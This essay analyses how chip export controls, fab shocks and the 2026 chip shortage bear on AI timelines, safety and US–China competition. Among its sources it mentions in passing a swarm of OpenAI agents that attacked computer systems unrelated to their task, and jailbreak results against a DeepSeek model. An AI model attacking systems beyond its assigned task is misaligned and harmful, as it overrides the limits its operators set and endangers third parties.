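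Some people who worry about AI risk go further and argue that policy on chip production matters much less than governments think. They argue that if AI takes off within a few years, a fab started today will come too late. TSMC's own figures support this. C.C. Wei told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full output. If AI instead develops gradually, adding perhaps 1–5% a year to economic growth, chips have time to move to wherever they earn the most. A ban then works like a large tax, raising the price for the barred buyer without ending the trade. Even the location of the data centres matters little on this argument, because customers can use a model over a network from anywhere, and the countries that use AI most gain the most, whoever makes the chips.

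Researchers who study export controls have replied that this view overlooks the years of delay. A buyer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and a developer needs another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. A ban on chips can therefore affect AI systems within one or two years, while a ban on chipmaking tools imposed in 2025 would take until about 2030. These researchers also argue that a country cannot replace lost chip supplies as it can oil, because no other supplier equals ASML in machines or TSMC in fabs. They say the shortage already forces Chinese developers to train models with less compute than American developers use.

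A proponent of the market argument conceded much of this. Chips are less interchangeable than the argument assumed, partly because a buyer cannot check that a chip has no hidden backdoor, and renting large amounts of compute is harder than it sounds. The proponent still doubted that production policy matters much, but accepted that export controls probably do.

That seems to me the right place to draw the line.

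Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona has little effect on who may buy the chips, which is what an export control changes. Forecast AI timelines have also shortened since the exchange. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, new fabs and tool bans will come too late to affect when it arrives, and a new chip ban would be barely in time. Both sides, though, like Brookings and Sullivan, were mostly arguing about national advantage rather than catastrophe.

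### Whether more time makes AI safer

The argument that a delay lowers risk by giving safety researchers and legislators more time assumes that their work continues at its normal pace while AI slows down. If a shortage halves the speed of AI progress but doesn't affect safety research, researchers get twice as much done for each step in capability, but if it halves the speed of both, they gain nothing. Safety research often consists of experiments on large models, which need chips, and in a shortage a university group may lose its compute well before a leading developer does. A shortage doesn't slow legislatures directly, but slower AI progress may give them less reason to act.

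The timing of the delay also matters. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is worth more to safety near the arrival date, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. A two-year chip shortage in 2012 would have given them two more years with nothing like a modern language model to study. The same shortage just before the arrival date could be far more useful, if it slowed the last steps rather than merely postponing them.

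A shortage has one advantage over a complete ban on AI development. It lets development continue slowly, so researchers have more time with each generation of models before the next arrives. During a ban, they would be stuck with old models, and they might face several new generations at once when it ended.

### Whether progress jumps when chips return

The overhang argument says that delay can make things worse, because ideas pile up while chips are scarce and progress jumps when supply returns. A simple model shows how. *Effective compute* is the training compute, C, multiplied by an algorithmic multiplier, A, which measures how much further better methods make each chip go:

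effective compute = A × C

If A and C each normally tripled every year (these figures are invented), effective compute would grow 81-fold in two years. If a shortage held C level for those two years while A kept growing, effective compute would grow only ninefold. If C then returned to its old trend overnight, effective compute would jump by the missing factor of nine, which is a year of normal progress. Safety researchers and regulators would lose that year at the most dangerous point.

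This can happen only if the chips come back suddenly. That is plausible after a legal limit on the size of training runs, because chips can be stockpiled while the limit is in force, as Kokotajlo argues about a pause. A fab fire leaves no such stockpile, and new chips arrive only as fast as the fabs can produce them. AI Impacts accordingly says that overhang does not apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. But if an accident stopped only the packaging lines, unpackaged dies could accumulate and reach the market in a rush once the lines reopened. A government could also lift an export control in a day, and sellers could then redirect existing supply to the country it had cut off.

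The view also requires new ideas to keep coming without new chips, but researchers need chips to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the growth of A depend on the compute available for experiments, so a shortage slows both A and C. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also treat experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

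Many of the best ideas also show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM for the same performance in small training runs, and 28 times less in runs a hundred times larger. The experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such advances, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. It estimates that the efficiency of training methods rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the scales developers actually used, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations.

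So ideas probably come more slowly in a shortage, and researchers may overlook the ones that would matter most later. This weakens the overhang argument but doesn't refute it. As Forethought points out, a method that saves a little compute today may save far more at a larger scale. If chips returned suddenly, the methods already known would make the jump bigger. The evidence also mostly concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. There is much less evidence about the later stages, which have recently brought large gains.

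AI systems that do research could also affect how much progress continues during a chip shortage. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which research labour can partly replace compute. In its example, unlimited labour with a fixed amount of compute speeds up software progress by a factor of about 32 at most. With a limit that high, many ideas could accumulate during a shortage. But these AI systems also need chips, so a shortage limits how many a developer can run.

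There is little historical evidence for a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that caught up after an outside event interrupted it. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled when the war began in 1939 and made no significant progress until 1963. It then rose very fast for two years as drivers began to use jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, but it did not quite regain its old trend.

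The comparison with chips is imperfect. Some of AI Impacts' explanations for the lack of examples, such as that governments rarely lift bans completely and that bans drive investors away, do not apply to a fab fire. But record-breaking cars caught up because engines had kept improving without them, and a chip shortage disrupts the supply of the technology that would have to keep improving. A jump after an ordinary fab accident therefore looks unlikely, and the overhang argument is a better objection to temporary limits on training than to the loss of a factory.

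### Uneven and deliberate shocks

Even the fire described at the start would affect some developers more than others. An accident at TSMC would cut the supply of Nvidia's and Google's chips but not of the chips that Huawei gets from fabs in China, so it would narrow the compute gap between the US and China. Among American developers, those with long contracts or the most money would lose least. These differences would hardly matter if the accident were small, but if it were large enough to delay AI by a year, they could change who leads and how closely the others follow, and so change P(conditions | date). The loss of Taiwan's fabs in a war would be the extreme case.

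Deliberate shocks fit the view less well than accidental ones. A government that loses access to chips because of a rival's decision can retaliate with export restrictions, pay for domestic fabs or conclude that the rival means to keep it down. A deliberate shock, unlike an accident, is also evidence about the government that chose it. The export controls of October 2022 were both deliberate and uneven. They did not make alignment itself harder, but they could still change which companies would have to solve it and how much time those companies thought they could spare.

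## The view that export controls are encouraging evidence

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think the export controls have improved the conditions under which dangerous AI will arrive. If the controls keep China well behind, American developers can slow down and make their systems safe before anyone overtakes them. And if governments can keep the best chips from a country as large as China, they may be able to govern compute for safety too. Either claim could be true without the other, because the first is about an effect of the controls and the second is about what the controls show governments can do.

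The best-known advocate of the first claim is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and gains from rules that hold them back. It would have a reason to support the controls even if they did nothing for safety, so its support is weak evidence that they improve safety.

### How Amodei's argument developed

In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies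 would certainly have that many chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with two countries able to build such systems. Otherwise it would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some of them probably smuggled. Amodei did not count this against the controls. He reasoned that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, roughly what these chips cost, but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

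That essay was almost entirely about national power. Amodei linked the controls to safety soon afterwards in an interview with ChinaTalk, when the interviewer asked how someone who had warned about AI races could favour them. He answered that if the two countries are level, neither has a reason to stop, and opponents of American safety laws can correctly say that China would jump ahead. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can gain such a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred to rely on export controls as far as possible, though he admitted that this "may be futile".

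Anthropic's official statements over the next year or so focused much more on gaining a lead than on how to use it. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. His stated aim was American "dominance". He also urged the government not to sell China chips of the H200's class. The government agreed to such sales that same month. Amodei then compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026).

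Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the good one, the United States has tightened its export controls and curbed distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the bad one, China is only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

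The paper gives evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the top 13 Chinese developers had published any safety test results. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, which is a different problem from keeping control of an AI system.

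None of the paper's three recommendations would require American developers to slow down. In the good future it describes, the American lead is still growing in 2028. If companies were using that lead to proceed more cautiously, it would normally shrink.

Four months later, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Now, he believed, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress,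 and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China.

Export controls determine how far this plan can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it as allowing democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Amodei's first essay therefore also asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access, the use of chips in other countries' data centres over a network (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan in November as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also backed three bills on chips. China's commerce ministry had already called the first essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony",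 so it is far from obvious that coordination with China is compatible with export controls.

### The controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime

The governance argument does not depend on anyone slowing down. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the export controls as a first step towards an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits and a record of who held each chip, and later add security features in the chips themselves.

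Belfield thinks chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The largest training runs are also hard to hide. He estimates that a single run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. His argument assumes that AI keeps improving mainly through more compute. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that.

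The export controls weaken one practical objection to such a regime, that no government would give up so profitable a trade or persuade its allies to do the same. The United States has restricted the trade since 2022 under presidents of both parties, and the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China for longer. Even *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in The Cairo Review, traces the controls largely to the idea of compute governance. Officials have also had to work out which chips count as dangerous and how to license them, and a treaty would need both a definition and a licensing system.

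But under Belfield's agreement, a country would earn its chips by regulating AI well, whereas passing a good safety law would not exempt China from the American controls. The controls are therefore decent evidence that a few states can withhold chips from a rival, but much weaker evidence that those states would supply a rival that behaved well or accept limits on their own developers.

### What has to be true

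Amodei's argument needs four premises: compute must be decisive, the leading developers must use their lead for safety, the lead must outlast the slowdown, and the states that control the chips must keep cooperating. Belfield's argument needs only the first and last. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true and a 49% chance that Belfield's two were. The premises are not independent, since a breakdown in cooperation would also shorten the lead. Still, needing fewer premises is a reason to find Belfield's governance argument easier to accept.

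The best supported of the four claims is that compute matters a great deal, and people outside Anthropic hold it too. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. It is less clear that compute is decisive. By Anthropic's account, American models were only "several months" ahead in May 2026 despite a far larger advantage in chips. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead to smuggling, remote access and distillation. Smuggling and remote access are ways to get compute, and better enforcement could reduce them. Distillation is harder to reconcile with the argument, because a company that copies the leader's results needs much less compute than the leader did, though Anthropic says it still needs a fair amount.

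How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. A developer with a 12-month lead that works at half speed would lose it in two years if its rival kept working at full speed. But if the rival keeps up partly by copying the leader, it will also slow down when there is less to copy, and the lead will last longer.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the same as the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment. That leaves no margin, even if everything goes well. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues more optimistically that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. He expects that compute to speed up America's progress more and more as AI takes over research. This suggests that the United States could lose some months and win them back later. But it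 would then be moving fastest near the end, when AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable for safety.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a lead of this kind is far too short. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China. If China refused a deal, he would still try to slow it down. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is, which changes in chip supply cannot settle.

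The chip-controlling states have cooperated, but not fully. Chhabra told the Senate that the Biden administration's work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had not gone far or fast enough to stop China from stockpiling chipmaking equipment. The H200 decision suggests that the United States may be one of the less reliable members of the group.

### Whether American companies would spend the lead on safety

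The export controls do nothing about competition between American companies. Suppose the leading American developer is 12 months ahead of China but only one month ahead of the next American company. If it stops for two months, it loses first place at home, however far behind China is. Anthropic has made the same point about itself, saying that a pause by one developer would only change who was in front. Downes (2026) repeats this statement in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

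The controls may even speed up the domestic race. American companies can buy the chips and memory that Chinese companies cannot, so some of the national lead comes from faster American development, which by Amodei's own reasoning leaves less time for care.

Amodei answered in the ChinaTalk interview that a single law can bind every American company, while nothing comparable can bind both America and China. On this view, the controls help indirectly by weakening the objection that safety rules would let China win. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Congress acting. In November 2026, four years after the first chip controls, Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of a law to limit the pace of AI development.

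Company leaders did become much more willing to talk about slowing down in 2026. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

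This is more agreement than a cynic would have predicted. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession for a company than delaying a product, and the agreement followed a frightening incident, not a sudden increase in the lead over China. The lead may have made it easier to agree, but the same leaders might have responded to the incident the same way with China right behind them.

AI companies still have commercial incentives to move fast. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few barely regulated companies racing for customers and investors, with Anthropic in front and preparing to go public. He doubts that such an industry should regulate itself. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026)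 replies that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

It would be better evidence if a leading company held back a finished model for months while an American rival released one. American developers were already ahead of China in 2023 and did not slow down, but this does not count heavily against them if Amodei is right that a pause then would have taught researchers little. He thinks models are now capable enough for a slowdown to be useful. If so, the behaviour of American companies since the summer of 2026 is the first real test of whether they will slow down for safety when they have a lead.

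## The view that export controls are discouraging evidence

People give three arguments for seeing the export controls as a bad sign, though few hold all of them. The race argument is that the controls show the United States and China treating AI as a contest, which makes an agreement on safety less likely. The lost-leverage argument is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, after which nobody can influence its AI development by withholding chips. The reversal argument is that a government that announces a limit on compute, fails to stop evasion, drops the limit and later revives it probably cannot maintain one when it matters most.

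### The race argument

Paul Triolo makes the race argument most forcefully, in The Cairo Review. He argues that safety rules cannot work worldwide unless China's government and companies take part, and that American efforts to hold China back have blocked progress towards such rules. He also blames the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that its owner could dominate every other country. If both governments believe such a lead is possible, neither can let the other gain it first or will want to discuss slowing down. His remedies include direct talks and looser controls on inference chips to build trust.

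China's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 fits this account. The foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer attributes this response partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. But he doubts the refusal is permanent, and thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

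Amodei wants the controls to protect a large American lead, which he sees as a cushion. Bauschard replies that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. He accepts that the United States must keep pace with China, but says Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country could have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. Only a specific gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side cannot stop, would change what either could do to the other.

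Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and only then considers what happens if they avoid them. The warning about a closing window is a better point. Even if Amodei is right about everything else, a lead long enough to allow a safety slowdown may also frighten the country that is behind.

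Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if the idea that the two countries are racing becomes widely accepted. A race would take time and money away from alignment work, make both countries more secretive, and hinder joint safety research, which Rendall et al. think might succeed even if treaties fail.

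The usual reply is that the rivalry is older than the controls. Almost three years before the October 2022 controls, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) reported that analysts and policymakers had identified AI hardware as a strategic asset in the competition with China. Triolo himself quotes Amodei warning in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anyone who knew this in 2022 should have learned little about the rivalry from the controls. The reply is a weaker argument that the controls were harmless, since they could still have made the existing rivalry worse.

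Companies may also have encouraged the controls for their own reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms using the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The more the controls resulted from lobbying, the weaker they are as evidence of what American officials believe.

Some people who work on export control policy reverse the race argument. They say China will agree to a mutual pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so if the United States gave up its chip advantage first, China would have no reason to agree. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. This requires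 Washington to be willing to ease the pressure in return. If the controls will stay whatever China does, as Amodei's phrase about "holding the line" suggests, they give China no reason to sign.

### The lost-leverage argument

A threat to cut off a country's chip supply works only while that country depends on it, and carrying out the threat gives the country a reason to end that dependence. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). An analyst estimated that its share had fallen to 55% by 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

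ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* explains how this might happen. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, while Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on research. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes this as the paradox of export controls, in which rules meant to hold China back often increase its self-reliance and research. It also lists slower AI progress as a cost of excessive controls, though someone worried about catastrophe might see that as a benefit.

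Satellite navigation is a precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, and they consider the parallel with frontier AI close.

Huang has the most obvious interest in this argument, because he sells the chips. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he was still defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence and warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. That same week a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his position on chip smuggling after 12 hours of questioning (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). ITIF, a think tank, sells no chips but argues largely from the revenue of firms that do. Triolo was a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge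 Group when he wrote *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, another essay critical of the controls. The argument also has academic supporters, such as Mueller, who writes in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States "is building the very rival it fears". But Mueller considers superintelligence a fantasy, so the leverage he thinks America is losing is commercial.

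Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, connects the argument to AI safety in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China, especially if on-chip verification, which uses features built into chips to let outsiders check how their owners use them, becomes useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, lists the same possible drawback. The US government can require these features in the American chips China buys, but once China makes its own chips, including them will require the Chinese government's consent. A treaty like Belfield's would then be harder to reach, even if the controls had worked well until that point.

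Ding concedes that the controls might be worth this loss of leverage. He also thinks the loss matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to have its main effects, because China would have time to replace American suppliers. Someone who expects AI systems to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 has much less reason to worry about losing leverage in the 2030s.

China wanted chip independence long before 2022. By ITIF's own figures, Beijing set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the same increase again would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. Three funds are too few to establish a trend, but if the controls account for the extra 44 billion, their effect was modest.

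But this reply leaves out the customers. By Huang's figure, Chinese companies still bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia after eight years of state funding. The funds could help Huawei make chips, but only the controls forced companies that preferred Nvidia chips to look elsewhere.

Defenders of the controls also say that critics should compare Chinese chipmaking today with how advanced it would be without any controls, rather than with its level in 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the interviewer suggests that without the controls SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel, and Chhabra agrees. This argument probably applies more to the controls on chipmaking tools than to the chip bans. ITIF also supports the tool controls, because it considers tools easier to control than chips. The lost-leverage argument therefore applies mainly to the chip bans, which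 create customers for Chinese fabs, while the tool controls limit what those fabs can make.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the compute gap in 2030, as a ratio, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chipmaking.

| | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rented access through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
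| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If the lost-leverage argument is entirely right, strict enforcement causes quick growth and looser controls cause slow growth. The gap in 2030 is then five under either policy. Under strict enforcement it is 12 in 2027, while under looser controls it never exceeds seven. So even on the critics' assumption, loosening the controls does not give the United States a bigger advantage this decade. It would, however, leave China more dependent on American chips in 2030, which matters for verification and for what happens afterwards.

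Even if the critics are right that the controls pushed China toward domestic chips, loosening them now may be too late to restore its dependence on American ones. Beijing recently withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, Kok and colleagues report, and has urged companies to use domestic chips. Rhodium Group had already judged in *Back to the Future* that keeping China dependent on American technology did not fit Beijing's aims.

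### The reversal argument

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) comes closest to stating the reversal argument in full. It calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", contrasts President Trump's loosening of the rules with Congress's efforts to tighten them, and says this leaves allies unable to plan. People who want stronger controls make a similar complaint. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes.

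The reasons for the changes matter as much as their number. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the government dropped its ban on the H20 because Huang personally lobbied against it. CSIS's *Export Controls* finds that the government has also used the controls to raise revenue and as bargaining chips in trade talks. A safety limit on compute would face the same pressures, and they would probably be stronger. Export controls make American chipmakers lose some foreign sales, but they also hurt a rival, which is popular with Americans, whereas a limit on training runs would make America's leading AI companies lose their main business and might help that rival. A government that gave way over the H20 seems unlikely to hold out against those companies.

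But export controls may still constrain companies that partly evade them. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Chinese firms were getting roughly 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad when the United States restricted remote access in November 2026. Tencent's president told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans (Kok and colleagues).

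How well this answers the argument depends on the purpose of the limit. To slow a rival, a control only has to make compute scarcer and more expensive, which it can do even if people often evade it. A rule meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous system could fail the first time somebody evades it. The record of the export controls is therefore more discouraging for a ban on superintelligence than for a policy where a few months' lead is at stake.

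### Where the arguments conflict

A critic cannot simply add these arguments together, because controls too weak to affect China's compute are a poor explanation for a hardened race. A proponent of the race argument can reply that Beijing reacts to Washington's intent, even if the controls fail. That is plausible for a government that sees containment as an insult, but then the harm comes from American hostility in general, and repealing the chip rules alone might not reduce it much.

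The conflict with the lost-leverage argument is greater, because Chinese companies have little reason to switch to Huawei if they can still get Nvidia's chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and these chips reduced demand for domestic ones.

Reversals in export policy, unlike smuggling, support the lost-leverage argument. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from these reversals that Washington could revoke, restore and again revoke access to chips on a political timetable. On this view, an on-off policy is worse than either a firm ban or open trade, because it gives China both a motive to replace American chips and time to do so while still using them.

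The same reversals also count against the race argument. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening, including the H200 sales, as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The H200 decision can reasonably make an observer more pessimistic about compute governance and less pessimistic about the race, but it would be a mistake to count it as bad news on both.

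### What each argument predicts

If the race argument is right, Beijing's willingness to discuss AI safety should change with American chip policy. It should have grown after the H200 decision of December 2025 and should shrink after the remote access rule of November 2026. If accidents or alarming test results influence Beijing more than chip rules do, as Singer thinks possible, the controls matter less to a safety agreement than Triolo believes.

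The lost-leverage argument implies that each new restriction will hurt China less than the last, and that Chinese companies will choose domestic chips even when they can legally buy better American ones. The complaints from Tencent and Alibaba show that America still had considerable leverage in November 2026. Beijing's refusal of the H200s only partly fits the argument, because the state, not the companies, refused them, and the state had wanted independence since at least 2014. A better test is what Chinese companies buy when neither government interferes.

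If the reversal argument is right, officials will undo the November rule as they did the earlier ones, by granting exceptions, neglecting enforcement or trading it away. Rhodium Group considers a muddled course most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. If the rule were still in place and steadily enforced at the end of 2027, after trade talks in which China had asked for its removal, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Its survival would be much weaker evidence if nobody had put serious pressure on the government to drop it.

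## How much a chip shortage slows AI progress

A chip shortage might delay advanced AI by a week or by several years. The 2026 shortage is the best test so far of which is more likely, because it hit AI companies directly, whereas the 2020–2022 shortage mostly hit carmakers. In 2026, AI companies could buy far fewer chips than they wanted, but AI progress still sped up.

### The shortage of 2026

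In 2024 and 2025, AI companies' most common shortage was electricity for their data centres. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production then became the tightest limit on how fast they could add compute. In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity, which makes the most advanced AI chips. By the end of the year it was using all of it, and sometimes delayed maintenance to exceed planned output. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and all the output of a fourth fab in Arizona before construction began.

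Memory was just as scarce. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory, and CNAS reports that some ordinary memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips grew to 63% by late 2025, partly because of scarcity and partly because each new generation of chips carries more memory. Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

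Both shortages are partly the result of chipmakers' caution after the previous shortage. They had expanded to meet the orders placed from 2020 to 2022, then found that many customers had ordered twice to be safe. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips was starting to rise quickly.

It is uncertain how long the shortage will last. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In May, CNAS expected chips to stay scarce at least until the end of 2026, while the chief executive of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. His estimate deserves somewhat less weight because a memory maker benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. In September, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) still described memory shortages across several industries, but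 it also raised the risk that new investment would end in overcapacity.

The number of AI chips kept growing through all of this. CNAS estimates that AI compute production grows more than threefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the combined memory bandwidth of newly shipped AI chips, meaning how fast they can read their memory, had been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. There was a shortage in 2026 because companies wanted even more chips than this growing supply provided.

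A company in this position has to ration its compute. According to CNAS, it can limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Anthropic tightened its customers' limits at peak hours in early 2026. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months, so paying customers were competing with its researchers for the same chips. Chips were so scarce that an H100, a 2023 model, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper.

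These choices affect the arrival date because only some of them slow AI progress. Research can continue as before if a company makes its customers wait, but it may lose far more than its share of the missing chips if the company protects customers from the shortage.

### AI progress in 2026

OpenAI's figures show the largest acceleration. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found the sevenfold speed-up in these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years.

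The number seven is less impressive than it sounds, because progress in the earlier period was unusually slow by this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of text.

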